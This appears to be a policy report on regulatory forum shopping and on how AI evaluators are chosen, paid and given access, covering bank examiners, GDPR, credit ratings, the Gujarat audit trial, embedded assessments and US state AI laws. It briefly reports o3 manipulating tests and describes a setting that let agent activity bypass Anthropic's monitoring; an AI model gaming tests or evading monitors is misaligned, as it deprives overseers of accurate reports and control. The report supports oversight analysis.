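Bankruptcy is a less clear case than patents because managers are not entirely free to choose the court. A bankrupt company often needs new loans to keep operating, so its lenders can insist on a court they trust. Suppliers and employees have much less influence. They benefit if the court's speed helps everyone recover more, but if it mainly helps managers keep their jobs or large lenders get paid first, other creditors bear the cost.

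### Two examiners for the same bank

Lawsuits vary so much that it can be hard to tell a lenient judge from a weak case. Bank supervision allows a cleaner comparison. State-chartered American banks have both a state regulator and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Since the mid-1990s, the two regulators have taken turns examining most healthy state banks below a certain size, with an exam every 12 or 18 months.

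*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used the rotation of state and federal examiners to compare how they treated the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Both rate banks on the same scale, from 1 for the soundest to 5 for the weakest. The rotation was fixed in advance, so banks could not choose their examiner for each visit, and federal examiners did not come only when a bank was in trouble.

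Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, so a bank's average rating tended to worsen after a federal visit and partly recover after a state one. The difference between federal and state examiners' ratings was about a third of the typical variation in a bank's rating over time.

Banks also held more capital, reported more bad loans and earned less after federal examinations. Some of these changes began in the six months before federal examiners arrived, which suggests that banks prepared for a tougher visit. Lending grew at about the same rate under either examiner, so there was no sign that federal strictness reduced credit.

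These differences alone cannot show whether federal examiners were too harsh or state examiners too soft. But banks that federal examiners had rated much worse than state examiners did were more likely to get into serious trouble later. A one-standard-deviation increase in that gap was associated with about a 40% higher likelihood of trouble. States with more lenient examiners also had higher rates of bank failure. Agarwal and colleagues accept that they cannot prove leniency caused these problems, and they note that the best number of troubled banks is not zero, because an economy needs some risky lending.

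State examiners were more lenient when the local economy was weak. When unemployment in the state was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal ratings grew by about half. Less training and experience also made state examiners more lenient. There was no evidence that they were lenient with banks in the hope of a job. Examiners in the tougher states were more likely to move into the financial industry later.

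Concern for local jobs can therefore make a regulator lenient even if nobody chose that regulator. Competition for banks might make this worse, and new banks were more common in states with softer examiners. State examiners were also about 30% more lenient towards a bank one standard deviation larger. Large banks can switch regulators more easily, but they also employ more people, pay more in fees and are harder to understand, so it is unclear from the study which of these explains the leniency.

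### Examining together or in turn

State and federal regulators used to both examine a state-chartered bank in the same year. A 1994 federal law meant to reduce paperwork encouraged them to take turns. For the two years before and after this change, Agarwal and colleagues compared these banks with similar nationally chartered banks and savings institutions, whose supervision stayed much the same.

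After the switch to alternating examinations, the state banks received better ratings and reported fewer bad loans, while their capital fell slightly. Their costs also fell, as Congress had intended. Agarwal and colleagues interpret the better ratings as a sign of weaker supervision. Their interpretation depends on the assumption that the stricter regulator had prevailed when both examined a bank at the same time. This is plausible, but they do not test it directly.

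This result supports the distinction between overlap in which a firm must answer to every regulator and overlap in which it can choose one. Banks had more to fear when both regulators examined them every time than when the strict one examined them only every other time. Although banks did not pick their examiner for each visit, replacing some of the stricter regulator's examinations with the other regulator's still weakened the stricter regulator's control.

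Banks can choose their regulators by changing their charter. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which oversaw savings institutions. Its previous regulators had begun scrutinising its property appraisals more closely and had criticised a risky type of mortgage. The OTS also supervised Washington Mutual, whose collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. A congressional investigation largely blamed the failure on delayed action, as the OTS and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation disagreed over how to treat the bank. Congress later abolished the OTS.

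Agarwal and colleagues cite studies by Richard Rosen and Marcelo Rezende that suggest banks seek softer regulators by changing charters, merging or relocating. But banks may also switch because state charters are often cheaper, or because they have branches in many states and prefer a single national regulator. Charter changes and relocations were also fairly rare in Agarwal and colleagues' main sample, and they did not depend on whether a state or federal examiner had been in charge. Countrywide shows what can go wrong, but it is not a typical case.

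### Choosing among international bodies

Countries that belong to both the World Trade Organization (WTO) and regional trade agreements can often choose where to bring a trade dispute. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, argues that they consider both their chance of winning and the precedent a ruling would set.

A WTO precedent affects a country's dealings with all the other members, while a regional one affects only a few. A government that hopes to reuse an argument against other countries may prefer the wider precedent. If it fears that others will use the argument against it, it may prefer the narrower one or decide not to bring a case. Busch examines a dispute over Mexican brooms, which Mexico took to a panel under the North American Free Trade Agreement, and one over Canadian magazines, which the United States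 took to the WTO.

This makes forum shopping harder to detect. A government might pass over the body most likely to rule for it and still be choosing strategically. Similarly, a developer might prefer a private settlement with a strict regulator to a public court victory that would clarify the law for its rivals.

Alter and Meunier (2007), in *The Politics of International Regime Complexity*, distinguish forum shopping from "regime shifting", which aims to change the rules. Developing countries that had lost arguments over drug patents at the WTO raised the issue in bodies such as the World Health Organization. They then used those bodies' statements to win more flexibility at the WTO. The overlap helped weaker countries challenge a rule that powerful ones had shaped.

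Alter and Meunier also summarise research by Judith Kelley on election monitors. Some governments invited monitors they expected to be friendly and made it hard for others to work. When the monitors disagreed, governments used the conflicting reports to defend suspect elections. The monitors also competed for publicity, so they concentrated in capital cities, where the journalists were.

But Kelley thinks that if the United Nations had become the dominant monitor, fewer governments might have allowed monitoring at all. AI testers that work by invitation, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, could face the same problem. Giving one tester a monopoly would stop developers from choosing an easier one, but some might then refuse testing altogether.

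Choice of forum may also be less common than the research on it suggests. Alter and Meunier attribute this view to Christina Davis, who studied overlapping trade bodies. Two institutions can cover the same subject without both being able to hear a particular dispute.

### How the EU's privacy law limits the choice

Under the GDPR, a company operating in several member states deals mainly with the regulator in the country where it has its main EU base. Many large American technology companies have theirs in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads many of the most important cases. A company can in effect choose its lead regulator by choosing where to put its base, though tax and staffing also affect that decision.

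Unlike the rules for American patent cases before 2017, the GDPR lets other regulators challenge the lead regulator's decisions. The lead regulator investigates and sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, which can object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, made up mainly of the national regulators, settles the dispute with a binding decision, which the lead regulator must follow in its final decision.

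A case against WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Facebook (now Meta), shows how much this can matter. The Data Protection Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* describes an investigation, opened in December 2018, into whether the company had told people clearly enough how it used their data. Two years later the Commission circulated a draft proposing a fine of €30 million to €50 million, and eight other regulators objected to parts of it.

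The German regulators called the proposed fine "hardly noticeable" for a company of Facebook's size. The objections also concerned Ireland's decision to propose a fine only for the most serious of the several violations it had found. The European Data Protection Board (2021) rejected this method because a company that broke the law many times would pay no more than one that committed only the worst violation. It told Ireland to take the other violations into account and increase the fine.

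The final fine was €225 million, 4.5 to 7.5 times what Ireland had first proposed. WhatsApp also had to fix the problems within three months instead of six, according to Lewis Silkin's *Record 225 million fine imposed by DPC in WhatsApp transparency decision*. The other regulators' main contribution was to increase the fine, since they accepted most of Ireland's findings, as The Journal, an Irish news site, pointed out.

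Another large correction came in a later case about Meta's transfers of personal data to the United States. Ireland's regulator had proposed no fine, but it fined the company €1.2 billion in 2023 after the board intervened.

### Why critics remain dissatisfied

Critics have long accused Ireland of being too lenient and too slow. Its handling of complaints about WhatsApp led to a public argument in 2021 between the Irish commissioner, Helen Dixon, and her German counterpart, Ulrich Kelber. The board's correction of the fine can be read as evidence that the safeguard worked or that the fine the lead regulator first proposed was far too low.

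The timing of the WhatsApp case supports the complaint about delay. Ireland took two years to produce a draft and another six months to refer the dispute to the board, which settled it in less than eight weeks. The formal objection process therefore added little to the total, and most of the time passed before the board could act. The draft may have taken so long partly because the case was complex, so the dates alone do not prove that Ireland was deliberately slow.

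The bigger weakness is that the other regulators can object only once the lead regulator has issued a draft decision. If it investigates too narrowly, the others may lack the evidence to show what it missed. If it never opens a case, they have no proposed fine to increase. They can take temporary measures in urgent cases, but these do not replace a full investigation. Comparing draft and final fines cannot measure under-enforcement, because it leaves out every case that never reached a draft.

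A 2025 EU regulation, which applies from 2027, sets deadlines for cross-border privacy investigations. It should help with slow cases if regulators keep to the deadlines, but it will do less about a regulator that investigates quickly and superficially.

Appeals cause further delay. WhatsApp challenged the board's decision, and a lower court dismissed the challenge without considering whether the decision was correct. The Court of Justice of the European Union reversed that ruling in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026) and sent the case back, more than seven years after the investigation began. The right to challenge the board is a reasonable protection for companies, since its decision effectively determined that WhatsApp had broken the law. But it means that even a quick correction can remain in dispute for years.

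### Which AI disputes let the developer choose

Developers have some choice of forum under privacy law. When Italy issued its 2023 order against OpenAI, the company had no EU base, so any national regulator could act against it directly. OpenAI has since made a Dublin subsidiary responsible for its European users' data, which makes Ireland the lead regulator for most cross-border cases. This is not evidence that OpenAI was seeking leniency.

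In the United States, a developer that challenges a federal order can often sue either in Washington, D.C., or where it is based. Its terms of service can also name the court for disputes with customers, but they do not bind regulators or people harmed by the model who never agreed to them. Injured people and state officials who sue a developer usually have the first choice of court, so any competition among courts for these cases would be more likely to favour them than the developer.

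The EU's AI Act gives developers little choice of regulator for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Only the European Commission can enforce the Act's rules for these models, which it does through its AI Office. A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative there, but choosing one in Dublin instead of Paris does not change who enforces these rules. National authorities still enforce many of the rules for products built on the models, and privacy regulators keep their own powers. A chatbot developer may therefore answer to the Commission for the model's safety and mainly to Ireland's privacy regulator for its use of personal data.

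Central enforcement prevents developers from shopping among national regulators, but it removes the safeguard that raised WhatsApp's fine. If the AI Office proposes a weak penalty for a developer, national regulators cannot take the matter to a board that can overrule the Office. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Office to a dangerous model, but the Office does not have to act.

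If the American banking results apply, the Office should be less protective of local jobs than a national regulator, because it is less tied to any one country's economy. But the Commission also wants to attract AI investment to Europe, and if that makes the Office lenient, nobody can choose a stricter enforcer.

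## Evaluators chosen and paid by the developer

A developer that hires a private evaluator picks the evaluator, negotiates what the evaluator may examine and publish, often pays the bill, and can choose someone else for the next model. This makes the paid evaluator the purest case of choose-one overlap. A technology company can influence which EU country leads its privacy cases by choosing where to put its base, but it cannot hire the regulator. An evaluator can also adjust its terms for one client, whereas a company that moves its charter to Nevada gets the same law as every other Nevada company.

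A developer can usually do without an evaluator, but a favorable report can reassure customers, investors and regulators. Illinois will also require large developers to hire an outside auditor from 2028. The more a favorable report is worth, the more a developer gains by making sure it gets one.

### Shopping, shading and selective publication

Someone selling a used car with worn brakes can get a favorable report from a mechanic in several ways. She can shop for a verdict by asking around for a lenient mechanic and hiring him. She can use a mechanic who relies on her for ten jobs a month and shades his verdict to keep her as a client, writing "some wear" instead of "unsafe". Or she can publish selectively, paying three honest mechanics and showing buyers only the best report.

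A developer can shop for a favorable evaluator only if some evaluators are more lenient than others. An evaluator can shade its findings even if it has no competitors, as long as it wants the developer's business. A developer can selectively publish favorable results even if no evaluator is lenient or dishonest, because honest measurements differ by chance.

Chance can greatly improve a developer's published results if it hires several evaluators and publishes only the best score. Suppose a model's true score on a safety test is 60, the pass mark is 70, and honest evaluators' results vary around the true score with a standard deviation of 10 points. One evaluator would pass the model 16% of the time. If the developer hired three and published the best result, the model would pass 40% of the time, and its published score would average about 68. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the best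 of three would average under 62, and the model would almost never pass.

Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp built a theory of credit ratings on this effect in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009). Every agency in their model rates bonds honestly, but the bond's issuer sees several ratings and decides which to publish. Agencies nearly agree about simple bonds, so the issuer gains little by choosing. They disagree more about complex ones, so the highest rating overstates the bond's quality by more. The theory assumes that investors take the published rating at face value, but an investor who suspected that the issuer had withheld lower ratings could discount it.

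AI models resemble complex bonds because evaluators are still working out how to test them. A developer that publishes only the favorable evaluations could therefore make a model look much safer than it is, even if every evaluator is honest.

### The Gujarat trial

The strongest evidence on whether evaluators shade their results comes from a trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state's most polluting plants must commission a yearly report from a private auditor, who measures their emissions and sends the results to the regulator. Before the trial, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator certified auditors and could withdraw their certification, but it rarely checked their readings.

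Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the regulator, which they reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The old system continued for 240 of them. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year they also tied auditors' pay to accuracy.

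Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit on particulates (the fine solids in smoke), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, a pattern that faulty instruments would be unlikely to produce.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came mainly from changing auditors' incentives rather than from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

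The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the control group, with most of the reduction at the plants that had polluted most. The effect is modest compared with the differences between plants, but few studies of inspectors show any effect on the harm that inspections are meant to prevent. The regulator began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015.

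The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Random assignment without repeat measurements might have achieved little, since an auditor could still have saved effort by inventing a plausible number. The regulator could also punish plants that exceeded a legal limit. An AI evaluator's report will change a developer's behaviour less if nobody acts on bad results.

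*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four researchers, reported a related experiment on government inspections in Gujarat. Plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely to be inspected, yet their average pollution did not fall significantly. The extra inspections found many minor violations that the regulator seldom punished. Fixing the incentives of existing inspectors may therefore do more good than adding inspections, and increasing the number of overseers may not improve safety.

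### Credit ratings and the value of a good name

Shopping is harder to demonstrate than shading, because nobody sees the verdict that a rejected auditor would have given. Early studies found that companies that dropped their auditor after a critical report seldom got a better report from the next one, which seemed to show that shopping failed. Clive Lennox argued in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (2000) that the new auditor's report should instead be compared with what the old auditor would have said that same year. He estimated that British companies would have received critical reports more often if they had made the opposite decision about whether to switch auditors. His result depends on how well his model predicts these hypothetical reports.

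Credit ratings offer a cleaner test of whether an evaluator's judgment depends on who pays. Investors originally paid for ratings, but Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970 and S&P did the same in 1974. Between those dates, both agencies rated many of the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the issuers. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie, found that Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P during this period. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

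Competition between credit rating agencies may make ratings less accurate, even though it lets investors turn to the most accurate agency. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch, which won more business in some industries than in others. As Fitch's share grew, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default. In 2015, Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang attributed the link to other differences between industries and found no sign that Fitch's growth had caused the inflation. The evidence on the effects of competition is therefore weaker than the evidence on the effects of who pays for the rating.

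Defenders of paid ratings reply that issuers have no use for a rating nobody trusts, so an agency that sacrifices its reputation for one fee will lose many later ones. Concern for reputation does sometimes keep standards high. When S&P entered the market for rating insurance companies, which A.M. Best had dominated, it set stricter standards than its rival. Neil Doherty, Anastasia Kartasheva and Richard Phillips found that stronger insurers chose to get a second rating from S&P, presumably to distinguish themselves from weaker companies with the same grade from A.M. Best.

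But damage to a rater's reputation can also make it more lenient. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) cites research finding that after errors forced S&P to withdraw some ratings, it won business back by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors. The paper also describes how American regulators began requiring banks and other institutions to hold highly rated bonds. Issuers then needed high ratings whether or not investors believed them, which weakened the penalty raters faced for being wrong.

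An evaluator's concern for its reputation protects the public best when mistakes become visible and the people who rely on the report can choose the evaluator. When a bond defaults, it becomes clear that its rating was too generous, often within a few years, but a careless report on an AI model's ability to help with a biological attack might never be discovered, or might be discovered only because an attack happens. Still, evaluators that depend on donations have a reputation to protect among researchers and donors, who may judge their work better than a developer's customers would.

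### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators used to test AI models mostly through a remote connection. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor its AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses, including a setting that, when changed, relabelled an agent's activity so that it bypassed the monitoring entirely. Remote testing of the model alone would not have revealed this flaw, because it was in Anthropic's own systems.

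In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work on those terms. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

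| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, with a team of six | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and records | A handful of models and selected safety tests |
| What the developer can remove from reports | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
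| Whether the evaluator can disclose the effect of redactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Both developers chose their own evaluators. OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce staff who work on its premises, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Neither METR nor Transluce accepts payment for this work, though both get free computing from the developers.

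Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. OpenAI's evaluators also control their own conclusions, but OpenAI can ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of its work as essential to its agreement with OpenAI. One limit is that Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

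Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. He seems to be right, since Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. METR's work at OpenAI is also narrower than its work at Anthropic. It begins with OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

Goodfire is the hardest to call an independent evaluator. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

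OpenAI's terms have advantages too. Its four evaluators are looking at different things, which makes it less likely that all of them will miss the same fault. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to the OpenAI board committee that can halt a release, so the committee will see any evidence in them that is redacted for the public.

### Dependence without payment

METR is funded mainly by donations, accepts no money from AI companies and turns down gifts from employees of frontier developers. That removes the incentive that corrupted Gujarat's auditors, but METR still needs developers to give it access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered models that anyone can download, made by the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba.

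METR has been unusually frank about how this affects its work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their best internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company could withdraw unannounced until it approved the release of its non-public information. METR says its need for good relationships with the companies made it slower to contest redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither "solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

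This is a mild form of shading. An evaluator should leave out claims it cannot defend, but METR does not describe applying the same caution to flattering claims. Letting companies leave silently also allowed selective publication, because a company that disliked its private results could have withdrawn before the public knew about them. All four companies stayed, so this did not affect the published report.

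Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot restrain Anthropic because the company can revoke whatever authority it gives. Gyges also points to social ties between METR's staff and AI companies' employees, which METR acknowledges, and thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify some of METR's staff. Anthropic's terms are generous, but the point about authority is hard to answer because no law obliges the company to keep them.

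METR has still published an unwelcome finding under those terms. Anthropic reported in August that its models had not crossed an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

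In the same episode, redactions made METR's findings harder to check. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a legitimate reason, but readers now have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they might otherwise have checked themselves.

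More redactions don't necessarily mean more interference, because an evaluator with deeper access will usually have more confidential information to redact. A few weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had worked only from the company's internal report, so they had less confidential information to reveal.

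METR receives support from Britain's AI Security Institute and has a small contract to advise the EU's AI Office on measuring the risk of losing control of AI. This money makes METR less dependent on developers, but if the Institute and the Office adopt METR's methods, they could share its blind spots.

There is no publicly documented case of a frontier developer dropping or replacing an evaluator because of a critical report. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR complained in April 2025 about having relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 model, which METR had caught manipulating tests. OpenAI has kept working with METR, which has since evaluated several more of its models.

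This record is encouraging but weak evidence that developers tolerate criticism. Embedded assessments are less than a year old, and a developer can decline to renew an agreement without giving a reason. It can also weaken an evaluation by giving the evaluator less time or access to fewer models, which attracts less attention than dismissing the evaluator.

### Licensed private regulators

Some people want to keep private evaluators competing, but under government supervision. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed the best-known version in 2020. A government would decide what outcomes AI companies must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate. It would then license private regulators, which would devise their own methods of achieving those outcomes. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, and the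 government would suspend or revoke the licence of any regulator whose clients failed to achieve the required outcomes.

Clark and Hadfield expect private regulation to attract more money and talent than governments can, and to speed up the invention of better tests. A government could also watch five or ten regulators more easily than a thousand companies. Unlike the evaluators now at Anthropic and OpenAI, the private regulators could impose requirements on their clients.

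They list many risks themselves. Private regulators might help clients cheat to win business. They might collude with one another, or one might grow so large that clients had no real alternative. Governments might take back control after an accident, or each might leave others to pay for supervision. Competition might never develop if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI. That last risk is serious for frontier models, because losing one large developer could ruin a private regulator.

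Clark and Hadfield blame the failure of credit rating agencies partly on the near absence of government supervision. They also note that so many financial rules relied on the largest agencies that no one could credibly threaten to remove them. As a second warning, they cite Boeing, whose own employees certified parts of its aircraft for the American aviation regulator. A 2015 government review found that one official responsible for overseeing nearly 400 such people had reviewed the work of nine in a year. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft later crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

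In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) use evolutionary game theory to model companies and private regulators that gradually copy whatever earns the most. They find that a government scheme that rewards regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour tends to fail. Companies learn which regulators are careful and behave well with them, so the careful regulators have nothing to catch and earn no reward. Bova and colleagues recommend that the government pay regulators by default and withhold the money when it finds that they missed something they should have caught.

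In an invented example, careful testing costs a regulator 25. If its only payment is a bounty of 100 for each violation it catches, a careful regulator whose clients all behave well loses 25. Suppose the government instead pays every regulator 60 unless it discovers a violation the regulator missed. The careful regulator then earns 35 after paying for testing. A careless regulator skips that expense, but its clients are reckless and it misses their violations 80% of the time. If the government discovers 60% of those misses, the careless regulator loses its payment 48% of the time and earns about 31 on average, so it would do better to be careful. If the government discovers only half of them, the careless regulator averages 36, slightly more than the careful one.

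The government therefore still needs people who can recognise a bad evaluation, which is difficult while experts disagree about what a good one looks like. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that talk of auditing is premature. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. The engineers in Gujarat could check a reading by putting a second probe in the same chimney, but having a second evaluator repeat an AI test does not settle whether it was the right test.

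American legislators have taken up a version of the idea, and its supporters now call the licensed bodies independent verification organisations. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, originally proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm. This would have encouraged developers to volunteer, but also to look for the easiest certifier. The defence resembles the rules that made credit ratings valuable even when investors doubted them. Such a bill is safer if someone other than the developer assigns the certifier, or if a careless certifier is liable for the harm.

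### Matching remedies to faults

| Fault | Remedy | What the remedy needs |
|---|---|---|
| The developer shops for a lenient evaluator | Random assignment | Several qualified evaluators |
| The evaluator shades its verdict to keep a client | Pooled fees and repeat tests | Someone independent to pay and to check |
| The developer publishes only good verdicts | A duty to register and publish every evaluation | Narrow rules on redaction |
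| A licensed evaluator is persistently careless | Withdrawal of its licence | Others able to take over its work |
| The developer limits access or time | A legal right of access | A regulator willing to enforce it |

Random assignment is the most direct way to stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, provided that they cannot ask for another one after a refusal. It also weakens an evaluator's motive to shade its findings, since a lenient evaluator cannot count on repeat business. But few organisations can test whether a frontier model could help with biological weapons, and fewer have staff whom a developer would trust with its secrets, so the list may be short, and choosing at random between two evaluators would change little.

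Under pooled fees, all developers would pay into a fund and an independent body would pay the evaluators. This would help firms that depend on fees from the developers they evaluate. It would help METR and Transluce less, because they already refuse payment but depend on developers for access. They would benefit more from a legal right to enter, ask for records and stay until they finish.

A duty to publish has to start before testing does, because if it covers only completed evaluations, developers can abandon one that is going badly without reporting it. Many countries require medical researchers to register clinical trials in advance for the same reason. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, with a narrow right for the developer to redact sensitive information and a statement of whether the redactions affect the conclusions. METR already has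 the right to make such a statement. It has also published its original review of a February report from Anthropic alongside an updated review and explained the differences, so readers can check whether its verdict softened.

Withdrawing a licence works mainly as a threat, and the threat is weak if there are only two or three licensed evaluators. Gujarat's regulator could already strike auditors off before the trial, but the false reports continued because hardly anyone repeated the measurements. Repeating a random sample of evaluations would make each of the other remedies more effective. It would also be fairly cheap, since a government would need to check only enough reports to make every evaluator think its own might be checked.

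## How US states and Washington have responded to each other's AI rules

Illinois will be the first American state to make large AI developers hire an outside auditor. Legislators in California and New York considered this requirement but dropped it. Illinois was the third state to legislate and demanded more than the first two, whereas competition to have the most lenient AI law should have led it to demand less.

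The three laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. They apply to companies that train frontier models, which all three states now define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The larger developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state. Several analysts have compared the laws, including John Bailey in an October 2026 report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

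### From SB 53 to SB 315

| Step | Developers with the heaviest duties | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum fine (first, repeat) | Outside audit | General rule-making power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act, June 2025 | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | 72 hours | $10 million, $30 million | No | No |
| California enacts SB 53, September 2025 | Over $500 million in annual revenue | 15 days | $1 million for any violation | No | No |
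| New York's governor signs the RAISE Act on condition that legislators amend it, December 2025 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| New York amends the RAISE Act, March 2026 | Over $500 million in annual revenue | 72 hours | $1 million, $3 million | No | Yes |
| Illinois enacts SB 315, July 2026 | Over $500 million in annual revenue | 72 hours | $1 million, $3 million | Yearly from 2028 | No |

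The reporting deadline and the lack of a general rule-making power in Illinois come from the state Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The signed law may differ in detail.

SB 53 raised standards by creating duties where none had existed, though by less than some Californian legislators had wanted. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, because of its far-reaching provisions, according to Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy*. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* reports that other proposals would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI systems. Newsom signed SB 53 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

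In December 2025, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed replacing the whole text of the RAISE Act with that of California's SB 53, almost word for word, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). New York governors can sign a bill in exchange for legislators' promise to amend it afterwards. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the bill without such a promise.

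New York legislators accepted California's text as the base but won back some of their own provisions. They kept the 72-hour deadline, which starts once a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, and obtained a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that developers must also explain in detail how they "handle" risks, while California requires them to explain only how they "approach" them. The amended version was weaker than the bill the legislature had passed but somewhat stricter than California's law.

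Illinois started from the same text but went further by requiring an audit. A similar requirement had failed in California, and New York's legislators had removed one before passing the RAISE Act. (Some law firm summaries, including Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, list an audit among the provisions New York's amendment dropped, but the text Hochul signed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), does not contain one.) The Illinois auditor will check whether a developer has met the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. A developer whose framework requires little could pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

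These steps look more like convergence on a common text than a race to raise or lower standards. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws use the same core template, and Dunne (2026) thinks they may be intentionally coordinated. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. A Republican sponsored the Michigan bill, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), so the idea appeals to more than one party.

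The optimistic prediction that the strictest rule will spread is partly right, because each later law kept most of California's SB 53 and added to it. But New York's original bill was the strictest, and the state weakened it to match California's law.

### What New York gave up

The bill that New York's legislature passed would have barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or a crime committed by an AI model acting on its own. The state attorney general could have asked a court to enforce the ban.

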